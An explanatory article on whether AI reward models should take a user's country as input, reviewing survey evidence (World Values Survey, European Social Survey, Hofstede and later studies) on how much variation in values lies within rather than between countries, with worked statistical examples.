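# Value differences within and between countries, and what they imply for preference models that take nationality as an input

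## Country-conditioned preference models and the surveys behind them

A reward model scores an AI system's answers by how much people would prefer them. Developers train it on human comparisons of answers, then use its scores to train a language model, the system behind a chatbot. An ordinary reward model gives an answer the same score for every user. Some newer designs also take the user's country as an input, so the same answer can score well for a user in Japan and badly for a user in Brazil.

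Preference models that take a user's country as input assume that values differ between countries, and international surveys have shown since the 1980s that they do. The surveys also show wide disagreement among people in the same country, usually wider than the gaps between national averages. The case for including country therefore depends heavily on how well it predicts what a user wants, which is an empirical question.

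### Training a reward model

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) describes a three-stage training process. Developers first train a language model to imitate good answers that people have written. They then show human raters pairs of machine-written answers to the same prompt, and train a reward model on the raters' choices. Finally, they adjust the language model so that its answers score higher on the reward model, with a penalty for changing too much from its starting point. Developers collect comparisons because people find it easier to pick the better of two answers than to write an ideal one, and because qualities such as tone or politeness have no single correct form.

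To turn choices into scores, most developers use the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons that dates from 1952. A textbook that shares its title with the survey by Liu and colleagues, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), sets out the derivation. Each answer has a hidden strength p, a positive number, and the chance that a rater prefers answer A to answer B is p(A) / (p(A) + p(B)). Replacing each strength p with exp(r), where the score r can be any number, and dividing top and bottom by exp(r(A)) gives

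P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(B) − r(A))).

When the two scores are equal, the formula gives a 50% probability that A is preferred. If A leads by one point, the probability is 73%, and if it leads by two, 88%. Training adjusts the scores to make the raters' choices as probable as possible, by minimising −log P(chosen answer preferred to rejected answer), averaged over all the comparisons. The formula uses only the difference between scores, so adding the same amount to every score does not change the probabilities.

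The formula also treats every disagreement between raters as noise around one underlying score. If 70% of choices favour A, the fitted scores are the same whether every rater picks A seven times in ten, or 70% of raters firmly prefer A and the other 30% firmly prefer B.

For many prompts, the rater's country hardly matters. Liu and colleagues illustrate their notation with two answers to a question about who the president of South Africa was. One model answered Jacob Zuma, while the other named Cyril Ramaphosa and suggested checking recent sources. The rater preferred the second answer, as raters almost anywhere probably would. The comparison comes from PRISM, a public collection of ratings in which, according to *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024), 1,500 participants described their backgrounds and then rated the answers of several language models. The project sought out prompts about values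 and cross-cultural controversies, where people disagree far more than they do about who holds an office.

### Adding a country to the score

Country conditioning means giving a preference model the user's or rater's country as an input, or training a separate model for each country. Either way the score now depends on a country c as well as on the answer:

P(A preferred to B, in country c) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(B, c) − r(A, c))).

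The prediction depends only on the difference between the answers' scores, so a country effect that raised every score by the same amount would cancel out. The country changes a prediction only when it raises or lowers one answer's score relative to another's. It might, for instance, raise the score of parenting advice that stresses obedience and lower the score of advice that stresses independence.

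The alternative is a pooled model, which developers train on ratings from all countries together, with no country input. Suppose 80% of raters live in country X, where 70% of people prefer answer A to answer B, and the other 20% live in country Y, where only 30% do. In the pooled data, 62% of choices favour A, and training gives A a lead of about 0.49 points in both countries. Users in Y then get a chatbot that leans towards A, although most people there prefer B. With country conditioning, A leads by 0.85 points in X and trails by 0.85 points in Y, which matches the majority preference in each country. However, the 30% of people in Y who prefer A are worse off than under the pooled model.

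*Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* (Oh, Deepak and colleagues, 2026) trained a separate reward model for each of seven countries on PRISM ratings. *PLURAL* (Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues, 2026) trained a separate language model for each country directly on comparisons, without a reward model. The related *CRISP* (2026) scores whether an answer is appropriate under a culture's norms, rather than whether an individual rater likes it.

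### Who supplies the ratings

Developers want country conditioning mainly because a pooled model reflects whichever countries supply most of the raters. American companies build many of the leading language models, and Rystrøm, Kirk and Hale (2025) write in *Multilingual != Multicultural* that these companies typically employ American crowd workers to rate answers. The exact mix of raters' countries is hard to establish from outside. *Rejected Dialects* (2025) notes that there is little public information about who rates the answers in most reward datasets.

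Even projects that set out to recruit globally end up with uneven samples. PRISM's participants came from 75 countries, but more than 40% of them were from the United States and the United Kingdom, according to Agarwal and colleagues. This was partly deliberate, since the project recruited 300 people in each of those two countries to match the census on age, gender and ethnicity, which was feasible there (*PRISM-X*, 2026). The other 73 countries contributed fewer than 900 people, an average of about twelve each. A more recent dataset, Community Alignment, has 3,500 raters but covers only five countries.

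Oh and colleagues responded to this imbalance by leaving out the American and British ratings, reasoning that these represent majority opinion. They trained on ratings from Chile, South Africa, New Zealand, Australia, Mexico, Israel and Canada, and had to drop several other countries with too few participants. A shortage of raters therefore makes a pooled model unfair to small countries and also makes it hard to train a separate model for each of them, which is one reason researchers have turned to surveys.

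### The World Values Survey and the European Social Survey

Ronald Inglehart, a political scientist at the University of Michigan, started the World Values Survey (WVS) in 1981 as an offshoot of the European Values Study. Its seventh wave ran from 2017 to 2022, and a final data update in April 2024 added India, surveyed in 2023 (European Values Study, *new dataset versions*). An eighth wave began in January 2024. The European Social Survey (ESS) has run since 2002 and covers a smaller region under stricter sampling rules. Its organisers require random selection at every stage and forbid fieldwork teams to replace people who refuse.

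| | WVS, wave 7 | ESS, round 11 |
|---|---|---|
| Fieldwork | 2017–2022, plus India in 2023 | 2023–2024 |
| Countries and territories | 66 | 30 (29 in Europe, and Israel) |
| Respondents | 97,220 | 50,116 |
| Minimum age | 18 (16 or 17 where people vote at that age) | 15 |
| Minimum effective sample per country | 1,200 as a rule; 1,000 in countries under 2 million people; 1,500 in very large or diverse ones | 1,500 as a rule; 800 in countries under 2 million people |

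The effective sample is the number of respondents, adjusted downward for features of the sampling design that reduce precision, such as interviewing several people in the same neighbourhood. A few countries fell short of the World Values Survey (WVS) minimum.

Both surveys sample residents of private households whatever their nationality or citizenship, so a Brazilian citizen who lives in Osaka counts towards the results for Japan. "Country" in this evidence means country of residence. A preference model that used the nationality on a person's passport would be using a somewhat different variable.

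Language limits who can take part. WVS teams must translate the questionnaire into every language spoken by at least 15% of a country's population, which can exclude many people in a country with dozens of languages. The documentation for GESIS's *Joint EVS/WVS 2017-2022 Dataset*, which merges the WVS with its European sister survey, lists Hindi as the only interview language in India and Urdu as the only one in Pakistan. The answers from such countries probably understate how much their inhabitants differ.

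One WVS question lists eleven qualities that children can learn at home, including independence, good manners, religious faith and obedience, and respondents may choose up to five as especially important. King's College London's *Parenting priorities* (2023) compares the answers in 24 countries. Obedience was chosen by 3% of respondents in Japan, 43% in Brazil and 58% in Nigeria. Few questions separate countries so sharply, but Brazilians are also divided among themselves. In the data file that IHSN's *World Values Survey* (2023) catalogues, 761 Brazilian respondents chose obedience and 1,001 did not. Most respondents in both Brazil and Japan left it out, but because they could choose only five qualities, this does not mean they rejected it.

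The European Social Survey's *ESS Round 11 Source Questionnaire* (2022) covers the same subject differently. Respondents rate the statement "Obedience and respect for authority are the most important values children should learn" on a five-point scale from "agree strongly" to "disagree strongly". They don't have to choose obedience over other qualities on a list, so the two surveys could give different impressions of the same population.

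The ESS also contains the Human Values Scale, developed by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz and used in much of the research on national differences. Respondents read short descriptions of a person and say how much that person is like them. One item described somebody who "thinks people should follow rules at all times, even when no-one is watching". *Revision and Cross-cultural Adaptation of the Human Values Scale for Self-completion Modes* (Sommer, Dorer and colleagues, 2025) reports that the survey used 21 such items up to round 11 and replaced them with 20 shorter ones from round 12, in 2025–26. Researchers cannot directly compare scores from the old and new versions.

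### Why AI researchers rely on these surveys

The surveys appeal to researchers because they have a thousand or more respondents per country, compared with PRISM's dozen or so, their samples aim to represent the whole adult population, and their data is free to download. Rystrøm and colleagues use the merged WVS file, with 156,658 respondents in 92 countries and territories, as their "ground truth" for cultural values. For each topic, they calculate the fraction of a country's respondents who are in favour, then check how closely a language model's answers follow those fractions. Agarwal and colleagues turn the survey into training data. They took 100 respondents from each of 20 countries, kept 41 groups of questions about what people ought to do, and had language models write scenarios with a preferred and a rejected answer to fit each respondent's views, producing about 500,000 comparisons.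 They argue that no feasible effort to recruit raters could match the survey's scale and rigour.

In *People Are Not Just Their Countries*, Wightman, Bied and De Bie (2026) chose the ESS over the WVS, partly because language models' training data very likely includes the WVS questions and published results. They add that some of the seventh wave's fieldwork took place during the Covid-19 pandemic. They also cite research finding that the WVS value scales allow meaningful comparison only among advanced post-industrial democracies, because people elsewhere may understand the questions differently.

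Another difficulty is that neither survey measures which chatbot answers people prefer. Someone who thinks obedience is important in children may still prefer a chatbot that lays out several approaches to parenting and leaves the decision to the user. The surveys show how values vary among people, but connecting those values to the comparisons developers use to train reward models takes additional evidence.

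### The argument against using country

The finding that people within a country disagree so much is the starting point for an argument against country conditioning, which runs as follows:

1. Most variation in values lies within countries, not between them.
2. A person's country is therefore weak evidence of what that person prefers.
3. An input that carries so little information is not worth its costs.
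4. Those costs fall on people whose preferences differ from those of their national majority.

If all four premises hold, developers should leave country out of their preference models. Each of them can be disputed.

Scholars disagree about how much weight to give the variation within countries. According to Wightman and colleagues, Fischer and Schwartz hold that values vary much more within countries than between them, while Akaliyski and colleagues defend nations as powerful cultural units. The share of variation that lies within countries may depend on which values and countries a survey covers.

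Premise 2 might not follow from premise 1. A modest difference between national averages might reverse the majority on a question, as it does in the example of countries X and Y, and small differences on many questions might add up.

Premise 3 is a comparison of information against drawbacks, so it depends on what the drawbacks are and what a developer would use instead of country. A user's country is easy to obtain, and a weak clue may be better than none when a chatbot has no other information about a new user. Country seems less useful if the user has already stated a preference.

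As for premise 4, a pooled model also reflects a majority, that of everyone in the pool. A person in Y who disagrees with most compatriots might do better with the pooled model, as the people who preferred answer A did. But another such person might disagree with the pooled majority too, and removing the country input would not help them.

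## How variation is divided between and within countries

To check whether most variation in values lies within countries, researchers usually use the variance, which is the average squared distance between people's answers and the overall mean. Because the distances are squared, the variation within countries and the variation between them add up exactly to the total.

### Splitting the variance

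A person's distance from the world mean has two steps: from the world mean to the mean of the person's country, and from there to the person. If x is the person's answer, m(c) is the mean of country c and m is the mean of everyone, then

x − m = (m(c) − m) + (x − m(c)).

Squaring the right-hand side gives the two squared distances plus twice their product. Inside any country, people's distances from their own country's mean add up to zero, so the products cancel out in the average over everyone. That leaves

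total variance = variance of country means + average variance inside countries,

where each country counts in proportion to its number of people. The between-country share is the variance of country means divided by the total variance.

Suppose that countries P and Q have four inhabitants each, who all rate a statement on a scale from 1 to 10.

| Country | Answers | Mean | Squared distances from the country mean | Variance inside the country |
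|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 3, 5, 7, 9 | 6 | 9, 1, 1, 9 | 5 |
| Q | 1, 3, 5, 7 | 4 | 9, 1, 1, 9 | 5 |

The overall mean is 5. Each country's mean is one point away from it, so the variance of the country means is 1. The average variance within the countries is 5, so the total variance should be 1 + 5 = 6. As a check, the eight squared distances from the overall mean are 4, 0, 4, 16, 16, 4, 0 and 4, which average 48 / 8 = 6. Differences between the countries account for 1/6 of the variance, or about 17%. People in P give higher answers on average, but an answer of 3, 5 or 7 could come from either country.

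This calculation treats the eight people as the whole population. In a survey, country means also differ by chance, depending on who was sampled. With n respondents per country, chance adds about 1/n of the within-country variance to the variance of the country means. Even if all countries were identical, a dataset with twelve people per country, roughly the average for most of PRISM's countries, would show a raw between-country share of about 8%. With 1,200 people per country, the share would be below 0.1%.

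The intraclass correlation (ICC) is an estimate of the share that allows for this. Researchers usually fit a model in which each answer is the sum of an overall mean, a country effect and a personal remainder, and then calculate

ICC = variance of country effects / (variance of country effects + variance of personal remainders).

The ICC is also the correlation between the answers of two people drawn at random from the same country, which explains its name. In the model, two people from the same country share only the country effect, so the covariance of their answers equals the variance of the country effects. An ICC of 0 means that people from the same country are no more alike than people from different countries, and an ICC of 1 means that everyone in a country gives the same answer.

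### The fixation index for categorical answers

Some survey questions have no meaningful average. One asks people to choose a political priority from a list that includes maintaining order and protecting freedom of speech. For such questions researchers can use the fixation index, F_ST, which comes from population genetics. Desmet, Ortuño-Ortín and Wacziarg (2015), in *Culture, Ethnicity and Diversity*, build it from the chance that two randomly chosen people give different answers. If fractions p₁, p₂ and so on of a population choose each answer, that chance is

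D = 1 − (p₁² + p₂² + …),

because p₁² is the chance that both people choose the first answer, p₂² the chance that both choose the second, and so on. Calculating D inside each country and averaging gives D(within), and calculating it for everyone together gives D(total). Then

F_ST = (D(total) − D(within)) / D(total).

For example, on the question about children's qualities, 3% of respondents in Japan and 43% in Brazil chose obedience. Two random people in Japan disagree about including it 5.8% of the time and two in Brazil 49.0% of the time, for an average of 27.4%. In a pool with equal numbers from both countries, 23% choose obedience and two random people disagree 35.4% of the time. F_ST is therefore (0.354 − 0.274) / 0.354, or 0.23. Even with this large a gap between the countries, more than three quarters of the disagreement lies within them. Most of that is in Brazil, because people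 in Japan are nearly unanimous.

Desmet and colleagues applied the measure to data from the WVS and its European sister survey for 1981 to 2008. On average across 76 countries, two people from the same country gave different answers to a random question 53% of the time. The rate ranged from 43% in Jordan to 60% in Zambia. With countries as the groups, F_ST was 0.074. These figures suggest that two people drawn from the whole pool would differ roughly 57% of the time.

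For yes-or-no questions, F_ST equals the between-country share of the variance when "yes" is counted as 1 and "no" as 0. With more than two possible answers, the two measures can disagree. If everyone in one country answers 5 on a ten-point scale, while in another half answer 1 and half answer 9, both means are 5. The between-country share is then zero, but F_ST is 0.6. Muthukrishna, Bell and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond western, educated, industrial, rich, and democratic (WEIRD) psychology*, favour F_ST partly because it compares all the answers in each country. They point out that Brazil and Turkey score 38 and 37 on a widely used index of individualism, although beliefs and values vary more in Brazil.

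F_ST also has weaknesses. It treats answers of 5 and 6 on a ten-point scale as no more alike than answers of 1 and 10. It can also be lower for groups that share no answers than for groups that do, as Desmet and colleagues show with two imaginary societies. In the first, 90% of one group choose answer b and 10% choose a, while the other group does the reverse, which gives an F_ST of 0.64. In the second, one group splits evenly between a and b and the other evenly between c and d. Anyone's answer then reveals their group, but F_ST is only 0.33 because people within each group disagree so often. This problem hardly affected the paper's results on ethnic groups. Across countries, F_ST had a correlation of 0.98 with an alternative index that avoids it.

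### What a share means for two compatriots

A share of variance is easier to picture as how often two people agree. Suppose a value is normally distributed, both among country means and among people within each country, and a question splits the world's population at the median. Two people drawn at random from the world then fall on the same side 50% of the time.

For two compatriots, the correlation between their values equals the between-country share. Statisticians have a formula for the chance that two normal variables with correlation ρ both lie above their medians:

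1/4 + arcsin(ρ) / (2π),

with the arcsine in radians. They usually call it Sheppard's theorem, although *Comparison of Spearman's rho and Kendall's tau* (2010) notes that Stieltjes proposed it earlier. Two compatriots are equally likely to both lie below the median, so doubling the formula gives

P(same side) = 1/2 + arcsin(share) / π.

| Between-country share | Chance that two compatriots fall on the same side |
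|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 0.05 | 51.6% |
| 0.10 | 53.2% |
| 0.20 | 56.4% |
| 0.31 | 60.0% |
| 0.50 | 66.7% |

If 10% of variation lies between countries, two people from the same country agree roughly three more times in every hundred than two people drawn from the whole world. Even if half of all variation lay between countries, a third of pairs from the same country would disagree.

These percentages apply only to questions that divide the world evenly. If 90% of people in every country say yes to something, two strangers agree 82% of the time whatever their countries, so high agreement among compatriots doesn't by itself show that country matters. The percentages also understate how well a developer could predict people's answers from survey data, because a country's average is a better guide to its people than one randomly chosen compatriot. Individual differences largely cancel out in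 the average.

### Statistical significance

Studies often report that countries differ "significantly" on some value. This means that if the countries were the same, chance would rarely produce a difference as large as the one observed. A significant difference can still be very small if the sample is big enough.

Suppose a survey interviews 1,200 people in each of two countries, and the country averages differ by a tenth of the standard deviation within each country. The standard deviation is the square root of the variance and measures how far people typically are from the average. The difference between the countries is statistically significant at the 5% level, but it accounts for only about 0.25% of the total variance.

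Desmet and colleagues found the same pattern among ethnic groups inside countries. For each question in each country, they tested whether ethnicity helped to predict the answers after controlling for age, sex, education and income. The result was significant in 43% of the tests, compared with about 5% expected by chance if ethnicity were irrelevant. However, the predictors explained little of the variance, averaging 2.7% without ethnicity and 4.1% with it.

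### Distances between countries

The share is calculated across all the countries in a study, so it can be small even when two of them are far apart. With a share of 0.10, the standard deviation of country means is a third of the standard deviation inside a typical country. If one country is two standard deviations of country means above the centre and another is two below, their averages are 1.33 within-country standard deviations apart, and about 91% of people in the higher country score above the average person in the lower one. Most pairs of countries are much closer than this, but for a developer who serves two countries at opposite ends of the range, country would be far more informative than the overall share suggests.

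Small differences on many questions can also add up. *Machine Learning Culture* tested how accurately classifiers could identify which of two countries a person belonged to. Average accuracy was 95.5% across 59 comparisons between the United States and another country, and 97.8% for comparisons with China.

Such accuracy is possible even if the share is small on every question. If two countries differ by half a within-country standard deviation on each question, the share is about 6%, and someone guessing a person's country from one answer would be right 60% of the time. With 50 answers that are independent within each country, accuracy would rise to 96%. Real answers overlap in what they measure, so reaching 96% would take more of them.

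A country-conditioned reward model starts from the user's country and has to predict how the user would react to one particular answer. Being able to identify a person's country from their answers to dozens of questions doesn't make this prediction much easier.

### The ecological fallacy

Researchers also correlate country-level variables, such as national income and the percentage of people who value obedience. These correlations can be close to 1 even when differences between countries make up a tiny share of the total variation, because averaging within each country removes the differences among individuals.

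A correlation between group averages can even have the opposite sign from the correlation among individuals. Robinson's *Ecological Correlations and the Behavior of Individuals* (1950) gives an example from the 1930 United States census. Among people aged ten and over, 9.9% of those born abroad were illiterate, compared with 3.1% of those born in the country. The correlation between foreign birth and illiteracy was 0.118 across individuals. But across the 48 states, the correlation between the percentage born abroad and the percentage illiterate was −0.526. Immigrants tended to live in states where illiteracy was low, so someone who saw only the state figures might have concluded that immigrants were more likely to be literate. When Robinson grouped the states into nine regions, the correlation was even more negative, at −0.619.

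The reversal is possible because covariance splits the same way as variance. The total covariance between two characteristics is the covariance of the area averages plus the average covariance within areas, and these two parts can have opposite signs. Robinson concluded that correlations between areas are not valid substitutes for correlations between individuals.

The ecological fallacy is the mistake of inferring something about an individual from their group's average. Suppose that in countries where more people value obedience, more people like a chatbot to give firm instructions. It would not follow that the people who value obedience are the ones who like firm instructions. To find that out, a researcher would need data on both from the same people.

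A group average can support a reasonable guess about an individual. In the earlier example of country Y, 70% of people prefer answer B to answer A. If a developer knows nothing else about a user in Y, it is reasonable to think that the user probably prefers B, with a 30% chance of being wrong, but it would be a mistake to treat the preference as settled.

### Why the share differs between studies

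The between-country share of variation in a value such as obedience depends partly on which countries a study includes. On the obedience question, F_ST is 0.23 for Japan and Brazil, 0.36 for Japan and Nigeria (where 58% chose obedience), and only 0.02 for Brazil and Nigeria. A survey of similar countries will usually produce a smaller share than a worldwide survey, even if people within each country vary just as much. This makes results from the European Social Survey hard to compare directly with those from the WVS.

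F_ST also depends on how much weight each country gets. In the earlier example, where 70% of people in country X and 30% in country Y prefer answer A, F_ST is 0.16 if the two countries count equally and 0.11 if X has 80% of the population. F_ST can therefore be as low as 0.11 even when the majorities in two countries prefer different answers.

Muthukrishna and colleagues weight countries by sample size when they calculate the average frequency of an answer, while other researchers weight by population or count every country equally. For a company deciding whether to condition on country, the most relevant weights would be its own user numbers in each country, which may differ greatly from a survey's sample sizes.

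The format of the question also affects the measured between-country share. If the share for an underlying value is 0.10 and a yes-or-no question splits people at the median, F_ST for the answers is only 0.064. It is lower because the answers don't record how far each person is from the dividing line.

Averaging several questions into one scale has a larger effect. Suppose the variance of answers to a single question is 10, of which 1 comes from country differences, 2 from people's lasting personal outlook, and 7 from reactions to the particular question and from survey error, such as misreadings. The between-country share is 10%. If a researcher averages ten such questions, the country and personal parts stay the same, but the remaining part shrinks from 7 to 0.7. The between-country share rises to 1/3.7, or 27%, although nobody's views have changed.

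That calculation assumes that countries differ in the same way on all ten questions. If a country is above average on some and below average on others, averaging also cancels part of the country difference, so the share may rise less or even fall.

Both figures can be correct, because the 10% figure is for answers to a single question and the 27% figure is for a person's general outlook on a topic. A reward model scores one answer to one prompt at a time, which is probably closer to the single-question case.

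## What surveys find about the share of values explained by country

Published estimates of the between-country share range from about 1% to about 40%. Some of that spread comes from the topic, since country explains more of the variation in religious views than in views on science. Much of the rest comes from method. Researchers who analyse individual answers tend to get smaller shares than those who analyse sample averages. The choice of measure also matters, since F_ST can be a third as large as the share of variance calculated from the same answers.

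### Hofstede's survey of IBM employees

The best-known scores for national values come from Geert Hofstede, whose book *Culture's Consequences* (1980) compared survey answers from IBM employees in different countries. Hofstede averaged the answers within each country to score it on four dimensions. Power distance is how far people with little power accept inequality as normal. Individualism is a preference for acting as an individual rather than as a member of a group. Masculinity, in Hofstede's sense, means valuing competition and success over care and quality of life. Uncertainty avoidance is how nervous people become in unpredictable situations.

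Many researchers later used Hofstede's country scores as if they described individuals, but his figures gave little support for this. Taras, Steel and Kirkman (2016) point out in *Does Country Equate with Culture?* that Hofstede acknowledged country accounted for just 4.2% of the variance in employees' answers. Gerhart and Fang (2005) reanalysed the data in *National culture and human resource management* and found shares of 1% to 7% for the questions behind the dimensions. With a share of 4.2%, two people from the same country would fall on the same side of an evenly divided question about 51.3% of the time, compared with 50% for two people picked at random from anywhere.

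This small share went largely unnoticed, partly because researchers focused on statistical significance. Gerhart (2008), in *How Much Does National Culture Constrain Organizational Culture?*, criticises Hofstede and others for this, and for using the F-statistic to measure the size of a difference. The F-statistic compares variation between groups with variation within them, but it also grows with the number of respondents. Gerhart's example is a study by Nelson and Gopalan of 288 organisations in the United States, Brazil and India. The three countries differed significantly on seven of 16 cultural dimensions, yet country explained only 1% of the variance on average.

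Hofstede's 4.2% may not apply to whole populations, because everyone surveyed worked for IBM. IBM employees within a country probably differ less from one another than the country's whole population does, which would make the between-country share larger. But a multinational may hire similar people wherever it operates, which would make the share smaller. The psychologist Shalom Schwartz argued that IBM's well-paid, highly educated staff were probably less typical of the population in countries such as El Salvador and Pakistan than in Switzerland or the United States. If the values of staff in poorer countries were closer to those of their foreign colleagues than their neighbours' values were, the survey would have understated how much countries differ.

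### Averages of samples instead of individuals

Taras and colleagues found a much larger share, with 16–21% of the variance lying between countries. They combined 558 studies that measured Hofstede's four dimensions, converted the results to a common scale, and sorted them into 32 countries and regions. They concluded that roughly 80% of variation in cultural values lies within countries.

Each data point behind that conclusion is the average of a sample, such as a class of students in Brazil or a group of managers in Germany, rather than one person's answers. The 80% is therefore variation among the averages of different samples from the same country. It leaves out almost all the disagreement among the people inside each sample.

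Suppose the variance of the sample averages is 100, with 18 from differences between countries and 82 from differences between samples in the same country, so the between-country share is 18%. If people in the same sample also differ from one another, with a variance of 300, the total variance among individuals is 400 and the share falls to 18/400, or 4.5%. The figure of 300 is invented, and Taras and colleagues could not have supplied a real one because most of the studies did not report how much their respondents varied. But the example shows that an 18% share for samples is compatible with a share for individuals close to Hofstede's 4.2%.

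Combining studies also has the opposite effect of reducing the between-country share. The 558 studies used eight families of questionnaires and took place in different decades. Taras and colleagues standardised the scores for each questionnaire, but a survey of Mexican students in 1985 and one of Mexican managers in 2005 could still differ because of the period or the translation, and the calculation counts such differences as variation within Mexico. Even so, the share for individuals is probably well below 16–21%, because people within a sample usually differ far more than sample averages do.

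In an earlier analysis of 508 studies, *Culture as a consequence*, Steel and Taras (2010) found that up to 90% of the variance in cultural values lay within countries. Taras and colleagues later summarised the result as 70–90% within countries and 10–30% between them. The two analyses share two researchers and cover much of the same literature, so their agreement is not independent confirmation.

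Gerhart reports another figure based on averages. It comes from GLOBE, a project that surveyed 17,730 middle managers in 951 organisations and 62 countries. Managers described the practices in their organisation, and GLOBE's researchers averaged each organisation's answers. Country accounted for 23% of the variance in these averages. The share ranged from 9% for loyalty to one's own group to 39% for planning ahead.

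Gerhart also separated the effect of country from that of national culture. Countries differ in their laws, markets and institutions as well as in their values, and measured differences in national culture explained only about a quarter of the 23%. This distinction matters less for a country-conditioned preference model, because a country input captures any stable difference between users in two countries, whatever its cause.

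The wording of a question could matter more. Gerhart expects people in the same country to disagree more when they report their own values than when they describe their country, because they may describe what is typical or even stereotypical. A question such as "How competitive are people here?" should therefore give a larger between-country share than "How important is competition to you?" Questions about people's own values are more relevant to a reward model, which has to predict users' own preferences.

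### Occupation and social class

Taras and colleagues also tested whether other groupings account for more of the variation in cultural values than country does. They sorted the samples by occupation into workers, clerks, professionals, middle managers, top managers, students and graduate students. Occupation accounted for about half of the variance in power distance, while country accounted for 16–21% across the four dimensions. Occupation also accounted for more of the variance in individualism than country did, but less of the variance in masculinity (12.8% against 18.5%).

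Socio-economic status gave similar results to occupation, but this adds little new evidence because the researchers estimated status largely from occupation. Education and decade of birth explained almost as much of the variation in power distance and uncertainty avoidance as country did. Age and gender explained almost none of the variation in values.

Using averages probably exaggerates how much more variation occupation explains than gender. Many studies survey only students or only managers, so their averages reflect whatever is distinctive about that occupation. Most samples include both men and women, so averaging hides most of any difference between them. The analysis could find almost no effect of gender even if men and women differed considerably. Occupation's share of one half also does not mean that a person's job explains half the variation in individual attitudes to power, because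 the share describes variation between sample averages.

Taras and colleagues argue that even on masculinity, occupation is the more meaningful grouping, because its F-statistic was 18.3, compared with 6.2 for country. They reason that country had an unfair advantage, since dividing the samples into 32 groups normally captures more variance than dividing them into seven. Adjusting for the number of groups is reasonable as a correction for chance, but the F-statistic goes further. It divides the explained variance by the number of groups minus one, which gives about 2.1 percentage points for occupation and 0.6 for country. A developer who wants to predict preferences would care about the total variance explained, and has little reason to favour a variable just because it has few categories.

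Several characteristics of countries appeared to explain more of the variance in values than country itself. Economic freedom and long-term unemployment, for example, each accounted for close to half of the variance in power distance. This would be impossible if every country had a single fixed level of economic freedom, because sorting countries into a few classes can only discard information about which country a sample came from. But Taras and colleagues matched each sample to conditions at the time of the survey, so a country could change class, and power distance was falling worldwide over the same decades. They had also merged some countries into regions, such as Scandinavia and the former Soviet republics.

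They suggest that a lawyer in Manhattan may share more work-related values with a lawyer in Shanghai than with a construction worker a few blocks away. Their data make this plausible but do not test it, because the data do not include individual lawyers or construction workers to compare. They note that settling the question would take a new survey recording each respondent's values, country and occupation.

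### All the questions in the World Values Survey

The World Values Survey (WVS) avoids the problem of averages because researchers can download each respondent's answers. Desmet and colleagues used individual answers of this kind to calculate an F_ST of 0.074, or 7.4%, for countries.

The study focused mainly on ethnic groups inside countries, which it identified by language in some places and by race in others. In Zambia, for example, over 99% of respondents were black but they spoke 18 languages, so language was the more informative category. The average F_ST for ethnic groups was 0.012, about a sixth of the figure for countries. Even in India, where ethnic groups differed most, the figure was lower than the one for countries. A country's ethnic diversity was also almost uncorrelated with how much its people disagreed about values.

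The share of variance explained by group can be low even when the groups differ greatly, if one of them is small. Suppose a minority makes up 5% of a country, and 90% of its members agree with a statement that only half of the majority accept. That difference accounts for 3% of the variance in the whole country. The 1.2% average shows that ethnicity explains little of the overall disagreement in most countries, but it doesn't rule out a minority whose views are very different.

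The 7.4% figure for countries also looks low compared with some later WVS results, and the choice of index may explain much of the gap. Most of the questions that Desmet and colleagues started from use ordered scales, but F_ST treats any two different answers as equally far apart.

| Answer | Country P | Country Q |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 10% |
| 2 | 30% | 20% |
| 3 | 20% | 30% |
| 4 | 10% | 40% |

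The two countries' means are 2 and 3, so the variance between the countries is 0.25. The variance within each country is 1, so the between-country share of the total is 0.25/1.25, or 20%. F_ST is instead based on how often two people give different answers, which is 70% of the time when they come from the same country and 75% when they come from the combined population. For the same answers, F_ST is therefore (0.75 − 0.70)/0.75, or 6.7%.

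Desmet and colleagues calculated a second index, based on the chi-squared statistic, which gives more weight to differences in rare answers. For countries it was 0.162, more than twice the F_ST. In the example of P and Q, the index equals the share of variance, 20%, but in general it isn't a share and can exceed 1.

All these numbers describe many countries at once, but a developer may want to compare just two. Muthukrishna and colleagues used F_ST to measure the cultural distance of other countries from the United States and, separately, from China. According to the Association for Psychological Science, researchers can use the same method to compare regions or social classes.

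An average F_ST for pairs of countries is not directly comparable with an F_ST for the whole world. Desmet and colleagues cite a study by Bell, Richerson and McElreath that found an average of 0.08 across 150 pairs of neighbouring countries, and describe it as remarkably close to their own worldwide figure of 0.074. But the variance between two randomly chosen, equally weighted countries is on average half the variance across all countries, so the typical figure for a pair should be around 0.04, and lower for neighbours. The two studies therefore agree less closely than they seem to, perhaps because they used different questions.

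### Basic values

Hofstede's questions were about work, and the WVS covers topics from corruption to the afterlife. Psychologists who study basic values focus more narrowly on how people rank general aims such as independence, security or helping others.

Fischer and Schwartz (2011), in *Whence differences in value priorities?*, examined three datasets to check whether their results depended on the questionnaire or the kind of respondent:

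| Questionnaire | Respondents | Countries | Number of people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schwartz Value Survey | Students and teachers | 67 | 41,968 |
| Portrait Values Questionnaire | Representative samples | 19, all in Europe | 42,359 |
| World Values Survey | Representative samples | 62 | 84,887 |

Across three datasets, Fischer and Schwartz found more agreement than disagreement between countries about which values matter most. People in nearly every country gave high importance to values connected with autonomy, relationships and competence, and people within the same country largely agreed about these values. The researchers concluded that their results refute strong claims that culture determines values.

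Conformity was the only type of value that seemed a good candidate for one that people share within a country but not across countries. This fits the large national differences in how many people think children should learn obedience. Being devout also varied considerably between countries, with a between-country share of about 25% in Fischer and Schwartz's study, as cited in *Progressing Discourse From "How Much a Human's Life is Cultural?"* (Palikot, Haas and Kryś, 2025).

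Fischer and Schwartz tested two other possible explanations for their results and ruled both out. The first is that people judge themselves against those around them. A fairly obedient person in a very obedient country might then report being only average, which would hide a real difference between countries. The second is that people in some countries tend to choose the ends of a scale, while people in others tend to choose the middle.

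People who share general aims can still disagree about what those aims require. People in two countries could value caring for their families equally but disagree about whether a daughter should move away for work. Palikot and colleagues mention earlier studies, by Lazar Stankov and others, in which social norms and attitudes varied more across cultures than values or personality did. Many chatbot prompts concern a particular decision, so the low shares of variation in basic values explained by country may understate how much country matters to the answers people prefer.

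### Differences between topics

In a December 2025 article in the *Journal of Cross-Cultural Psychology*, Palikot and colleagues asked where culture matters rather than how much. They used the seventh wave of the WVS, with 87,882 respondents in 59 countries, calculated the intraclass correlation (ICC) for each of 243 variables, and averaged the results within topics.

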